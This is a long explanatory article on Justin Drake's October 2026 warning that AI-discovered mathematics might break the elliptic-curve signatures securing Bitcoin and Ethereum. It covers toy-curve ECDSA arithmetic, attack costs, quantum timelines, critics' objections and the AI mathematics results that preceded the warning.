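# Justin Drake's warning that AI could break elliptic-curve cryptography within months

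## How do elliptic-curve signatures protect a wallet?

Elliptic-curve cryptography is a family of methods for encrypting data and signing messages, all based on one problem about points on a curve. Secure websites, messaging apps and electronic passports use it, as do Bitcoin and Ethereum, whose holders authorise each payment with an elliptic-curve signature. Stone (2026) reports in *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?* that on 7 October 2026 Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, warned that mathematics done by AI might break those signatures before quantum computers can, "in the worst case in months not years". Nobody had shown a working attack when Stone wrote, on 24 October. How likely an attack is depends on exactly what makes the signatures secure, most of which can be shown with arithmetic small enough to do by hand.

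### Keys, addresses and signatures

A wallet is a program or device that stores private keys. A private key is a secret whole number that the wallet picks at random from a range so large that guessing it is hopeless. From the private key the wallet computes a public key, which other people may see, and from the public key it computes an address, the string of characters others send money to. To make a payment, the wallet uses the private key and the payment details to produce a signature, which is a pair of numbers. Others can check the signature using only the public key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the US government's specification for such schemes, describes a signature as a way to verify who signed the data and that the data is intact.

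*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google's quantum computing group that Drake co-wrote, describes Bitcoin as a ledger of amounts that people have received and not yet spent, rather than a set of ordinary accounts. Each amount has a "locking script", a small puzzle that requires a valid signature in all the standard cases. Owning bitcoin therefore means knowing a private key. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent transfer, but blockchains (the public ledgers on which cryptocurrencies run) tend to offer no recourse, so one forged signature is enough for a permanent theft.

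A wallet's address is computed from its private key, a secret number, in two steps. Curve arithmetic turns the private key into the public key, and a hash function, a kind of digital fingerprinting, turns the public key into the address. Both steps are quick to compute, and cryptographers believe both are infeasible to reverse, though for different reasons. Drake's warning concerns the curve arithmetic.

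### Adding points on a curve

In cryptography, an elliptic curve is a finite set of points. Each point is a pair of whole numbers (x, y) that satisfies an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b "modulo p", meaning that only the remainder after division by a fixed prime number p counts. For example, (2, 12) is on the curve y² = x³ + 7 modulo 43, because 12² = 144 and 2³ + 7 = 15 both leave remainder 15 when divided by 43. This curve has 31 points, including an extra "point at infinity" that behaves like zero.

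What makes the list useful is a rule for adding two points to get a third. Certicom Research's *SEC 1* (2009), an industry standard for elliptic-curve cryptography, gives it as follows. For two points with different x-coordinates, first compute a slope, λ = (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). The sum then has the coordinates

x₃ = λ² − x₁ − x₂ and y₃ = λ(x₁ − x₃) − y₁,

all modulo p. To add a point to itself, use λ = (3x₁² + a)/(2y₁) instead. On a smooth curve drawn on paper this amounts to drawing a line through two points, finding where it meets the curve again, and reflecting that third point in the horizontal axis. Modulo 43 the picture becomes a scatter of dots, but the algebra still works. Division needs a word of explanation: dividing by 2 modulo 43 means multiplying by 22, because 2 × 22 = 44, which leaves remainder 1.

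We call the point (2, 12) G, for "generator", and double it. The slope is 12/24, or one half, which is 22 in this arithmetic. So x₃ = 22² − 4 = 480, which leaves remainder 7, and y₃ = 22 × (2 − 7) − 12 = −122, which also leaves 7. So 2G = (7, 7). Doubling repeatedly gives 4G = (21, 18), 8G = (32, 40) and 16G = (38, 22). Reaching 16G this way takes four doublings instead of fifteen additions. Other multiples are sums of these points, so 23G is 16G + 4G + 2G + G. This method, called double-and-add, multiplies a point by a 256-bit number in at most 255 doublings and 255 additions, which a phone can do easily.

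Let the private key be d = 16. The public key is then Q = 16G = (38, 22). Finding d from G and Q alone is called the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. The coordinates give little help because they follow no obvious pattern from one multiple of G to the next. The first five multiples, for example, have x-coordinates 2, 7, 35, 21 and 12. An attacker can list all 31 points on this curve, but a real curve has too many to list.

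Bitcoin and Ethereum both sign payments using a curve called secp256k1. Certicom Research's *SEC 2* (2010) sets out its parameters. In the name, "sec" stands for Standards for Efficient Cryptography, "p" for arithmetic modulo a prime, "256" for the length of that prime in bits, and "k" for a Koblitz curve (a type with extra symmetry that speeds up calculation), while "1" is a serial number. The equation is the one above, y² = x³ + 7, but the prime is 2²⁵⁶ − 2³² − 977 instead of 43. The number of points on the curve is also prime and is slightly less than 2²⁵⁶, a 78-digit number.

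### Signing and checking a payment

ECDSA, the elliptic-curve digital signature algorithm, is Bitcoin's original signature scheme, and Ethereum users still sign with it. The signer hashes the payment details to get a number z, then picks a new secret number k for each signature. Below, n is the number of points on the curve, and k⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k modulo n. The example uses z = 10 and k = 4.

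| Step | General rule | Toy curve, n = 31, d = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Signer computes a one-time point | R = kG | R = 4G = (21, 18) |
| Signer takes its x-coordinate | r = x-coordinate of R, mod n | r = 21 |
| Signer mixes in the private key | s = k⁻¹(z + rd) mod n | s = 8 × (10 + 21 × 16) mod 31 = 9 |
| Checker computes two multipliers | u₁ = zs⁻¹ mod n, u₂ = rs⁻¹ mod n | u₁ = 10 × 7 mod 31 = 8, u₂ = 21 × 7 mod 31 = 23 |
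| Checker combines public points | u₁G + u₂Q | 8G + 23Q = (32, 40) + (21, 25) = (21, 18) |
| Checker compares | accept if the x-coordinate mod n equals r | 21 = 21, so accept |

The signature is the pair (r, s), here (21, 9). The checker gets back to 4G without learning 4 or 16. This always happens because rearranging the formula for s gives k = u₁ + u₂d modulo n, so u₁G + u₂Q = (u₁ + u₂d)G = kG.

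Suppose a thief intercepts the signed payment and alters it, so that its hash becomes 11 instead of 10. The checker's first multiplier changes from 8 to 15, and the sum is now the point (40, 25). Since 40 modulo 31 is 9, which does not match r = 21, the network rejects the payment. To produce a matching s for the altered payment, the thief would need d or k.

The one-time number k needs as much protection as the private key, because anyone who learns k can calculate the private key as d = r⁻¹(sk − z). In the example, this gives 3 × (9 × 4 − 10) = 78, or 16 modulo 31. Certicom Research also includes a procedure for recovering the public key Q from a signature and the message, to within a small number of candidates. The example signature leaves two candidates, (38, 22) and (34, 3). A user therefore cannot sign a payment and still keep the public key private.

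Since a 2021 upgrade, Bitcoin has also accepted Schnorr signatures. These use different equations, but Babbush and colleagues point out that they depend on the same discrete logarithm problem. A method that solved it would break both schemes.

### The cost of working backwards

The simplest attack tries d = 1, 2, 3, ... until dG matches Q. For secp256k1, this takes about 2²⁵⁵ attempts on average. A much better attack, which has been in textbooks for decades, looks for two different calculations that give the same point.

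The attacker computes many points of the form aG + bQ, recording the numbers a and b used for each, until two different combinations give the same point. If aG + bQ equals a′G + b′Q, then a + bd and a′ + b′d must be equal modulo n, and d is the only unknown in that equation. This method finds the toy key almost immediately. Doubling Q = (38, 22) gives (2, 12), which is G, so 2d leaves remainder 1 modulo 31, and d is 16.

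Coincidences appear surprisingly early, for the same reason that two people in a fairly small group often share a birthday. A collection of W points contains roughly W²/2 pairs, and each pair has about a 1 in n chance of matching, so a match becomes likely once W reaches about the square root of n. In 1978, the mathematician John Pollard published a version of this search, now known as Pollard's rho. With a later refinement, its expected number of steps is √(πn/4), according to Certicom Research, where a step is roughly one point addition. That comes to about five steps for the toy curve and about 2¹²⁸ for secp256k1.

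That number is roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that performed a billion billion point additions every second would need about eleven trillion years. Small curves are easy to break. ECDLP LIVE's *How fast can you break an elliptic curve?*, a public site that tracks attacks on curves of different sizes, lists a 36-bit curve as a warm-up for a web browser, at 2¹⁸ or about 260,000 operations, and a 112-bit curve at 2⁵⁶. The scheme is attractive because two more bits of key length double the attacker's work but add only a few operations for the honest user.

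Cryptographers measure the work needed to break a scheme in bits of security. Under one definition in NIST's *security strength* glossary entry, a scheme has S bits of security if breaking it should take roughly 2^S basic operations. secp256k1, with its 256-bit keys, has about 128 bits of security, and the toy curve has about two and a half. RSA, the older public-key system that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, needs 3,072-bit keys to reach 128 bits of security, because mathematicians have found much better methods for factoring than for solving the curve problem.

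A security level in bits describes the best known attack, so a new algorithm can lower it suddenly without any change to the curve. But it would have to fall a long way before anyone lost money. NIST no longer considers 80 bits sufficiently secure, and to bring secp256k1 down to even that level, a new method would have to beat Pollard's by a factor of 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion. A major mathematical discovery could still leave every wallet safe, which is one reason it matters that Drake defined a "break" in practical terms, as finding one private key in about a week on hardware that already exists.

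### Hardness as an assumption

The one-line algebra above proves that a correctly made ECDSA signature passes the check. But the claim that nobody can find d from Q in reasonable time is a hardness assumption, an unproved belief that no fast method exists for a given problem. Babbush and colleagues also call this an assumption and place it at the heart of most cryptocurrency security. Certicom Research's standard similarly defines t bits of security to mean that solving the problem "is believed to take approximately" 2^t operations.

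People sometimes mistake a theorem about "generic" algorithms for the missing proof. These algorithms add points and test whether two are equal but make no other use of the coordinates. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a paper on quantum attacks, summarizes the argument. A generic algorithm on a classical (non-quantum) computer gets information about d only from collisions, when two points turn out to be equal. After W operations it holds W + 2 points, counting G and Q, and therefore about W²/2 pairs, and each informative pair can collide for at most one value of d. With 2⁴⁰ operations, such an algorithm can pick the right key out of at most about 2⁸⁰ candidates. To cover all 2²⁵⁶, it needs on the order of 2¹²⁸ operations, so Pollard's method is close to the best possible among generic classical algorithms.

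The theorem covers only generic methods, but a real attacker can also use the coordinates, which are numbers with an algebraic structure that some cleverer method might exploit. The assumption therefore rests on experience. Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller proposed elliptic curves for cryptography in 1985, and specialists have attacked them ever since. Certicom Research reported in late 2008 that it knew of no general subexponential algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows more slowly with key length than any exponential function. Such an algorithm might still be far too slow to use at 256 bits, but finding one would overturn a long-held expectation.

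By the time of that standard, researchers had found special-purpose attacks on three classes of curve, and its rules exclude all of them. The companion document calls curves generated from a random seed "extremely unlikely" to fall to future attacks of this kind. secp256k1 was not generated from a random seed. This has led to no known weakness, but it leaves secp256k1 with less assurance against such attacks than secp256r1, which was randomly generated.

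A proof that secp256k1 is hard to break would settle the matter, but no such proof exists. It would be a remarkable result, because it would also prove that P is not equal to NP, meaning that some problems whose answers are quick to check are not quick to solve. Without a proof, confidence in secp256k1 rests largely on people's failed attempts to break it, and much of the argument over Drake's warning is about how far to trust that record once AI systems join the search.

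### Hash functions, addresses and mining

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the one Bitcoin relies on most, returns 256 bits, and changing one letter of the input produces an output that looks unrelated. It is designed to make it infeasible to recover an input from its output or to find two inputs with the same output. ECDSA needs the second property because the signer signs only the hash z. If two payments shared a hash, a signature on one would be valid for the other.

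In a common type of Bitcoin address, a hash also hides the owner's public key. The blockchain records only the hash until the owner spends, which requires publishing the public key and a signature. The network then checks that the key matches the recorded hash and that the signature matches the key. Babbush and colleagues explain that before the owner spends, someone who could derive private keys from public keys would have no public key to start from, unless it had leaked in some other way. Afterwards the public key stays on the blockchain permanently, so it is exposed for any coins still at that address or sent there later.

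Some addresses expose the public key from the start. Bitcoin's earliest format wrote it directly into the ledger, and Taproot, a format introduced in the 2021 upgrade, does much the same with a slightly modified key. Even a careful owner has to reveal the public key to make a payment. The payment then waits in a public queue until a new block includes it, and new blocks arrive about every ten minutes on average. A fast enough attacker could compute the private key during the wait and send a competing payment with a higher fee.

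Mining, which news coverage often confuses with signing, does not use private keys. Miners gather payments into blocks and compete to find a number that, when included in the block, makes the block's SHA-256 hash fall below a set threshold. They search by trial and error on an enormous scale. Someone who found a shortcut through SHA-256 might produce blocks faster than everyone else, and with enough of an advantage could delay payments or undo recent ones. They still could not spend a stranger's coins, because every node also checks the signatures in each block. A thief who can compute private keys needs no mining power, because the forged payment is valid under every rule the network applies and honest miners will include it like any other.

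The separation is less clear on Ethereum, which no longer uses mining. Instead, validators deposit Ether and vote on new blocks using signatures. Babbush and colleagues note that these signatures also rely on the discrete logarithm problem, though validators and ordinary accounts use different schemes. A general method for solving the problem on elliptic curves could therefore threaten both Ethereum accounts and the way the network agrees on its ledger.

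### Quantum computers and Q-Day

A quantum computer could run Shor's algorithm, which computes combinations of G and Q for a vast number of multipliers at once and uses interference to find a pattern from which d can be calculated. The number of steps grows as a modest power of the key length, whereas with Pollard's method it grows exponentially, so a 256-bit key would offer little protection against a large and reliable enough quantum computer.

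Q-Day is the popular name for the day a quantum computer can break the public-key cryptography now in use. Judging by public results, it still looks some way off. In April 2026 Project Eleven, a company that promotes quantum-resistant cryptography, awarded one bitcoin for breaking a 15-bit elliptic-curve key on a publicly accessible quantum computer, which it called the largest public demonstration of its kind. A classical computer using Pollard's method would need fewer than 200 steps to break a key of that size. Babbush and colleagues caution against taking comfort from such comparisons, because a quantum computer that overcame its engineering obstacles could move from small keys to 256-bit ones with little warning. They estimate that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break secp256k1 in minutes. Most planning for the end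 of elliptic-curve signatures has assumed a quantum attack, but the attack in Drake's warning would run on classical hardware.

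## What did Drake say, and how sure was he?

Drake knows the subject unusually well, and he has a stake in how people see it. He works for the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit organisation that supports Ethereum's development. Torpey (2026), in *Cryptographers Urgently Debating Whether AI Could Break Bitcoin's Security 'in Months'*, says he works there on scaling, consensus (how the network agrees on its ledger) and, more recently, protection against quantum computers. In January 2026 Drake announced that the foundation had formed a post-quantum team under Thomas Coratger. Two months later he was a co-author of the quantum paper by Babbush and colleagues at Google. Torpey also notes that Drake has routinely criticised the plans of Bitcoin, Ethereum's rival, for funding its long-term security and prefers Ethereum's.

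### His earlier timetable for quantum computers

Before October, Drake's public warnings were about quantum computers. In *Ethereum's quantum plan Before Q-Day with Justin Drake* (2025), the transcript of an interview with the podcast Bankless, he gave 2032 as his "personal Q-Day". The transcript is dated July 2025, but a host refers to January 2025 as "a year ago", so the interview probably took place in early 2026.

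Drake told the hosts that the machines might arrive later than that date, but that people had to prepare for the worst case. He said the chance of Q-Day in 2032 was "at least" 1%, and more likely in double digits. He wanted Ethereum to be fully post-quantum by 2029, which would leave about three years to spare.

Google's estimate of just under half a million physical qubits followed on 31 March 2026. Physical qubits are error-prone, and hundreds of them have to work together to make one reliable "logical" qubit. Drake's rule of thumb in the interview was five or six logical qubits for each of the 256 bits in secp256k1, or about 1,500 in all. At the time, engineers could make roughly one logical qubit. Google's figure matches Drake's rule if each logical qubit takes about 330 physical ones. Drake said earlier estimates had run to tens of millions of physical qubits, and a 2025 paper had brought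 the figure down to a million. Stone points out that half a million is still far beyond any existing machine. Better ideas had brought the estimate down, and Drake had seen some of that work from the inside.

Drake then gave more definite odds of 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2032, according to Bankless' *Justin Drake Puts Quantum "Q-Day" Odds at 50% by 2032*, an undated report written after the Google paper. The startup Oratomic had also claimed that 10,000 physical qubits might be enough on neutral-atom hardware, a figure Drake called "mind-bogglingly low". Drake's odds are a forecast that anyone can later compare with events, but they cover only quantum attacks.

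### The post of 7 October

On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results from an internal model. Drake responded the next day in a post on X. *Initiate 'bunker mode' to protect crypto from AI, says Justin Drake* (Wise, 2026) reports that the post drew millions of views. News reports quote excerpts from it. The post opened by asking the blockchain industry to "calmly begin planning" for bunker mode, his name for keeping funds at addresses whose public keys nobody has seen.

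Drake's reason was the OpenAI release. Tangermann (2026), in *Crypto Gurus Concerned AI Is Poised to Crack Blockchain Math*, quotes him as writing that it "made it clear that mathematical superintelligence is upon us", and links to the post. "Upon us" can mean that something has arrived or that it is about to. Drake went on to say that people were "about to live through" weeks containing centuries of mathematical progress, which places most of the progress in the future.

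None of the quoted passages defines "mathematical superintelligence". The term would usually mean an AI system that outperforms the best human mathematicians across all of mathematics. Solving several hundred problems is evidence of that but far from proof, and it is even weaker evidence about whether an AI could solve one particular problem on elliptic curves.

In the sentence that caused the alarm, quoted by Torpey, Drake wrote that in his opinion it was "now reasonable to brace for the possibility that ECDSA breaks before qday", and he put the worst case at "months not years". His first claim is that an attack using ordinary computers might come before a quantum one. Given even odds of Q-Day by 2032, an attack in 2029 or 2030 could still fit that claim. His second claim is about the earliest date for which people should be ready, and "months" applies only to that.

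### What would count as a break

Drake defined a break as "fast private key recovery" on "available hardware". He gave a week as an example of fast, and a large cluster of GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI, as an example of the hardware, so the definition has no exact limit on time or hardware.

An attacker who needed a week to break each key could not intercept a Bitcoin payment while it waited for a block. The attacker would have to target public keys that had been visible for some time, and one cluster would break about fifty a year. Drake had described much the same situation in *Ethereum's quantum plan Before Q-Day with Justin Drake*, where he said the first quantum computers might take a week or a month to break each key. He said signatures would then be "kind of broken", and only the richest addresses would be worth attacking.

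He later quantified the idea. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months*, published on 2 December 2026, reports a scale in bits of security but doesn't cite an interview, talk or post as its source. The last two columns below are calculated from the number of bits.

| Security level | Drake's assessment, as EconoTimes reports it | Steps in an attack | Steps per second to finish in a week |
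|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | Roughly where current curves stand | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 5.6 × 10³² |
| 100 bits | Still beyond nation-states | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 80 bits | Could be within a nation-state's reach | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| About 60 bits | Within reach of a large GPU cluster | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.9 × 10¹² |

The bottom row fits the October definition well. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would finish in a week if each chip ran about 190 million steps a second. A government might be able to steal keys before Drake's definition was met, since 80 bits takes about a million times as much work as 60.

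secp256k1 would have to lose 68 bits of security to get from the top row to the bottom one, which would take an attack about 3 × 10²⁰ times faster than the best one in the textbooks. A tenfold speed-up, the size of improvement that Bankless credits to Google's quantum work, removes a little over three bits, so it would take about twenty of them. Gradual tuning is therefore unlikely to break the curve within months. Antipov (2026), in *Сколько осталось криптокошелькам?* ("How long do crypto wallets have left?"), explains that Drake meant a new algorithm that makes the calculation drastically easier. Such an algorithm could remove most of the 68 bits at once.

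Drake was asking people to prepare for an algorithm for ordinary computers that nobody had shown to exist. In quantum computing, by contrast, researchers already have Shor's algorithm and are reducing the size of the machine it needs.

### The argument in steps

Drake made his argument informally, in a social media post, and left some steps unstated. The argument runs roughly as follows, with the steps put in order and the gaps filled in.

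1. The security of ECDSA rests on a hardness assumption, so a new algorithm could undo it.
2. AI is about to produce mathematical discoveries far faster than people ever have.
3. Elliptic curves are a softer target for such discoveries than hash functions are.
4. Published results understate what AI companies and governments know about cryptanalysis.
5. An attack on ordinary computers would need no new machine, so theft could follow soon after discovery.
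6. Therefore ECDSA might break before Q-Day, and in the worst case within months.

Cryptographers agree on the first premise. The fifth follows from Drake's definition of a break, and it explains why this danger might come with less warning than the quantum one. Outsiders can see some of the money, staff and years of engineering that go into building a quantum computer, but an algorithm can be stored in a file without their knowing.

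Critics disputed the step from the second premise to the conclusion. Rob Hamilton, who runs the bitcoin custody and insurance firm AnchorWatch, replied that Drake had not shown which part of the mathematics behind ECDSA was weakening. Torpey reports that Hamilton called the warning a "strict hypothetical" and asked for progress on mathematics related to ECDSA. Hamilton did not say that a break was impossible. Yehuda Lindell, head of cryptography at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, made the stronger objection that a model's ability to prove theorems does not show that problems assumed to be hard are easy. He saw "no evidence whatsoever" of a break in long-standing assumptions such as the one behind elliptic curves. He also disputed the third premise, arguing that hash functions have historically broken more often than curves.

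Both objections count against a prediction, but they count less against what Drake wrote, because he said only that a break was possible, which takes much less support than saying it is likely. If nobody can prove that the problem is hard, and the effort going into mathematics suddenly rises, then the chance that someone solves it presumably rises too. But that reasoning doesn't show how large the chance is or when a solution might come, and Drake needs both to justify "months". He would have to show that the new systems are good at this kind of problem or that a faster algorithm exists, and he does neither in the quoted parts of the post.

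The fourth premise is the most unusual because it treats an absence of evidence as a reason for concern. OpenAI's release contained little cryptography, and Torpey reports that Drake considered this significant. "Backroom interventionism is my base case," Drake wrote, meaning that he expected government pressure behind the scenes. But the model may have been weaker at cryptanalysis, or OpenAI may have given it few problems of that kind. Since either would also explain the absence, it makes intervention more likely only for someone who already had good reason to expect more cryptography in the release.

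Drake wrote that he had seen the US government censor academic work on quantum cryptanalysis "first-hand", and the Google paper is an example of what he meant. According to Bankless, Google's team first discussed the work with the government. The team then withheld its key improvements and published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone has a result without revealing how it works. Drake called this academic censorship. The French researcher André Schrottenloher soon rediscovered the main improvement independently, and Google's Craig Gidney admitted he had withheld the same trick for a year under pressure.

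Those events show that researchers have withheld results about attacks on this curve, but not that an AI company was withholding a classical attack on it in October. Later news made secrecy at the companies look more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, wrote on 5 December that non-public findings at OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted a warning from the National Security Agency, the US government's code-breaking and code-making body. He also wrote that, as far as outsiders could tell, "cracked" was the wrong word for what the companies had found.

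### Worst case or forecast?

A worst case is the bad end of what someone thinks could happen. By itself it doesn't include a probability, whereas a forecast describes what someone expects, ideally with a probability. Someone who thought there was a 2% chance of a break by the following summer could honestly have written Drake's sentence, and so could someone who thought the chance was 60%.

Drake seems to have chosen his words carefully. He used "base case" for government secrecy, which he expected, and "worst case" for a break within months. He also hedged the claim about ECDSA with "IMO" and "possibility". He gave no percentage for it in the quoted passages, although he had given percentages for quantum computers earlier in the year. Torpey reports that he told holders not to rush, because a hurried migration would do more harm than good. That advice is sensible for a danger that may never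 arrive, but harder to reconcile with a belief that wallets would probably be broken by the spring.

When Drake named 2032 as his personal Q-Day, the lowest probability he would give it was 1%. This suggests he may have taken "months" seriously while thinking the chance was similarly small. That is an inference from his earlier remarks, and in October he may have thought the chance was much higher.

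Much of the coverage lost the distinction between bracing for a possibility and predicting it. Wise opened by reporting "a prediction that AI will 'break' elliptic curve cryptography within 'months'". The words "break" and "months" are Drake's, but "will" is not. Wise also said Drake regarded the coming breakthrough as "essentially inevitable". Edison's headline, *AI Could Break Bitcoin in Months. Cryptographers Are Taking the Threat Seriously*, keeps "could" but drops the worst-case qualifier, and the line beneath it adds that cryptographers see no evidence for the claim. Torpey's headline also stops at "in Months", although the full sentence appears a few paragraphs down.

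Antipov did better because he gives a few months only as the worst case, both in his headline and in his closing paragraph, where he adds that nobody had demonstrated a working method.

Drake is partly responsible for the confusion. He carefully hedged his sentence about ECDSA signatures, but he put it next to unhedged ones about superintelligence and centuries of progress, and he called for a mass migration of assets. A reader who assumed he was as sure about ECDSA as he sounded in the rest of the post would conclude roughly what Wise reported.

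### What he said in December

EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security*, dated 1 December 2026, reports that Drake thought attacks by classical computers could come between 2027 and 2028 if AI improved mathematical analysis. This article, too, cites no interview or talk as its source, so his exact wording and any odds he attached are unconfirmed. It uses the phrase "new avenue" for attacking the cryptography, which could mean something well short of recovering a key in a week.

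The reported window, from the beginning of 2027 to the end of 2028, fits the October post. When Drake wrote that post, the window's start was less than three months away and its end more than two years off, so "months not years" matches the start. The whole window falls before 2030, the year by which he had given quantum computers a 10% chance. It should not be read as a revision of his 2032 date, which came with even odds, because the window was reported without odds. He may hold both views, since they concern different attacks.

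EconoTimes also reports that the foundation had set up a team to study attacks on elliptic curves and had given it access to undisclosed advanced AI models. The team's work would test the warning more directly than counting solved problems in other branches of mathematics. The foundation's new target for upgrading Ethereum was mid-2028, by which time three-quarters of Drake's window would have passed.

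In the 2 December article, Drake again spoke of "months", but made the milder claim that AI could expose non-quantum weaknesses in blockchain cryptography in that time. Such a weakness may reduce security by a few bits without putting any wallet in danger. He thought RSA was the most likely to be broken first, followed by discrete logarithm systems, both the older kind that uses ordinary modular arithmetic and the kind that uses elliptic curves.

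He also described how a break might become public without immediate thefts, if a company showed that an attack existed but kept the method secret. Drake estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about nine months behind unreleased ones, so blockchains might have that long to migrate before others could find the method too. This depends on the first discoverer being willing to announce the attack. The schedule would also be tight for Ethereum, because nine months from a January 2027 announcement would end in October 2027, well before the mid-2028 target.

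## Which mathematical results prompted the warning?

Drake pointed to OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, but he names no theorem in the quoted parts of his post, so identifying the results that alarmed him is partly guesswork. A paper from outside the release, dated the day before it, overturned two long-trusted hardness assumptions, which makes it a closer match for his worry than most of what OpenAI posted. Nothing quoted from Drake confirms that he had it in mind. The refutation of another famous assumption and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came weeks after his post, so they cannot have prompted the warning, though they are relevant to whether he was right.

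### OpenAI's release of 6 October

OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, arranged in 372 groups. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, each result either settles an open problem or makes substantial progress on one, and a single AI agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, adds that OpenAI acted on the recommendation of an advisory group that includes the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten.

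OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so 372 results is a success rate of about 9%. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow also pointed out the low success rate the next day in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), and added that none of the results brought anyone closer to settling whether P equals NP. Drake is worried about one particular problem, which could easily be among the roughly 90% that such a model cannot solve.

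On the other hand, the attempts took little computing. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, reports OpenAI's estimate that each result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of its chatbot. If the failures took the same amount, all 4,000 attempts were equivalent to 12,000 hours of ChatGPT Pro, or about 500 days of continuous use by one person. A company or a government could use thousands of times as much computing on a single problem it cared about.

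According to Aaronson, only some of the results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that software can check step by step. OpenAI warned that results without such a proof might contain errors, and it withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. Three out of 722 is a low rate, but a day is very little time to check hundreds of difficult papers.

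Errors like these would matter less for an attack on wallets than for a theorem. Anyone can test a recovered private key by multiplying G by it and comparing the result with the public key, so a thief would not need to prove that the method always works or understand why it does.

Most of the release consists of proofs of mathematical statements, but Aaronson's highlights also include faster algorithms. One multiplies two n-digit numbers in slightly less than n log n steps, a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. Aaronson gives its running time as n(log n)^0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". For numbers a trillion bits long, that exponent saves less than one step in a trillion. Curve arithmetic consists largely of multiplying 256-bit numbers, so a much faster method would speed up both Pollard's attack and legitimate signing, but this one would make no noticeable difference to either.

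Another algorithm multiplies two n-by-n grids of numbers in about n^2.25 steps, down from the previous record of just under n^2.372. For 10,000-by-10,000 grids, that is roughly a threefold saving if the two methods have similar overheads. The improvement is large by the standards of the field, but Drake's definition of a break requires an attack about 3 × 10²⁰ times faster than Pollard's.

### The Navier–Stokes result

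OpenAI's release followed a summer in which AI had settled several famous problems. In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing idea in algebra, with an equation short enough for a tweet, according to Scientific American's *The summer AI ate math*. The article also reports that mathematicians using Anthropic and OpenAI models had solved the first Millennium Prize problem in 20 years, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. It does not name the problem. This was presumably the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, since Planet Musings, a collection of physics blogs, dates OpenAI's claim to have solved "a key question" about those equations to September.

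The equations describe how fluids flow. The prize question is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth forever or can reach infinite speed at some point. A proof of either answer would win the prize, but neither would give anyone a faster way to compute something. The result supports Drake's warning only as evidence that AI can help with extremely hard mathematics.

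### 3SUM and shortest paths

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 5 October 2026) presents an algorithm, discovered by Anthropic's Claude, that refutes two hypotheses about how fast a computer can solve everyday-looking problems.

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list −7, −1, 2, 5, 9, for example, −7 + 2 + 5 = 0. The textbook method sorts the list, takes each number in turn, and searches inwards from both ends for two others that bring the sum to zero. For a list of n numbers, this takes about n steps per number, or n² in all. Decades of work had sped this up only slightly, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no algorithm could lower the exponent 2 by any fixed amount.

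The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network, such as towns joined by roads of known length. A standard method takes each town in turn as a possible stopover and checks whether going through it shortens the route between each pair of towns. With n towns, that makes n³ checks. The corresponding hypothesis was that no algorithm could lower the exponent below 3.

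The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. The table shows the share of steps they save, on the generous assumption that each step takes as much work as in the textbook method.

| Size of input, n | Saving for 3SUM | Saving for shortest paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 1 million | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| 1 billion | 1.6% | 1.0% |

Halving the work for 3SUM would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. In practice there would be no saving, because this notation hides overheads that Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe as "enormous".

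Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both problems into multiplying two grids of numbers, or matrices, one with N rows and D columns and the other with D rows and N columns, where D is much smaller than N. The product has N² entries, but at most N²/√D of them are needed. Calculating those entries one at a time takes about N²√D steps, while fast matrix multiplication takes roughly N² because it produces every entry. Claude's algorithm is fairly simple. It starts from a fast multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which breaks the calculation into a branching tree of smaller ones, and follows only the branches that lead to a needed entry. This takes about N²/D^0.063 steps.

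Nearly everything in that recipe is more than forty years old. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, both leading specialists in matrix multiplication, mention in a footnote that they had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. Human experts could therefore have found the missing idea earlier.

An Anthropic employee had asked an internal research model to work on open problems in the theory of cryptography. One task was to verify and improve proposed cryptographic constructions that rely on a related problem being hard, that of finding groups of points in a network whose connections add up to zero. Instead, the model found the algorithm that undermines this assumption, in a session of 16 million tokens (fragments of words) without human input. Anthropic showed the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September, and they simplified and extended it. Claude later checked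 the main results in Lean.

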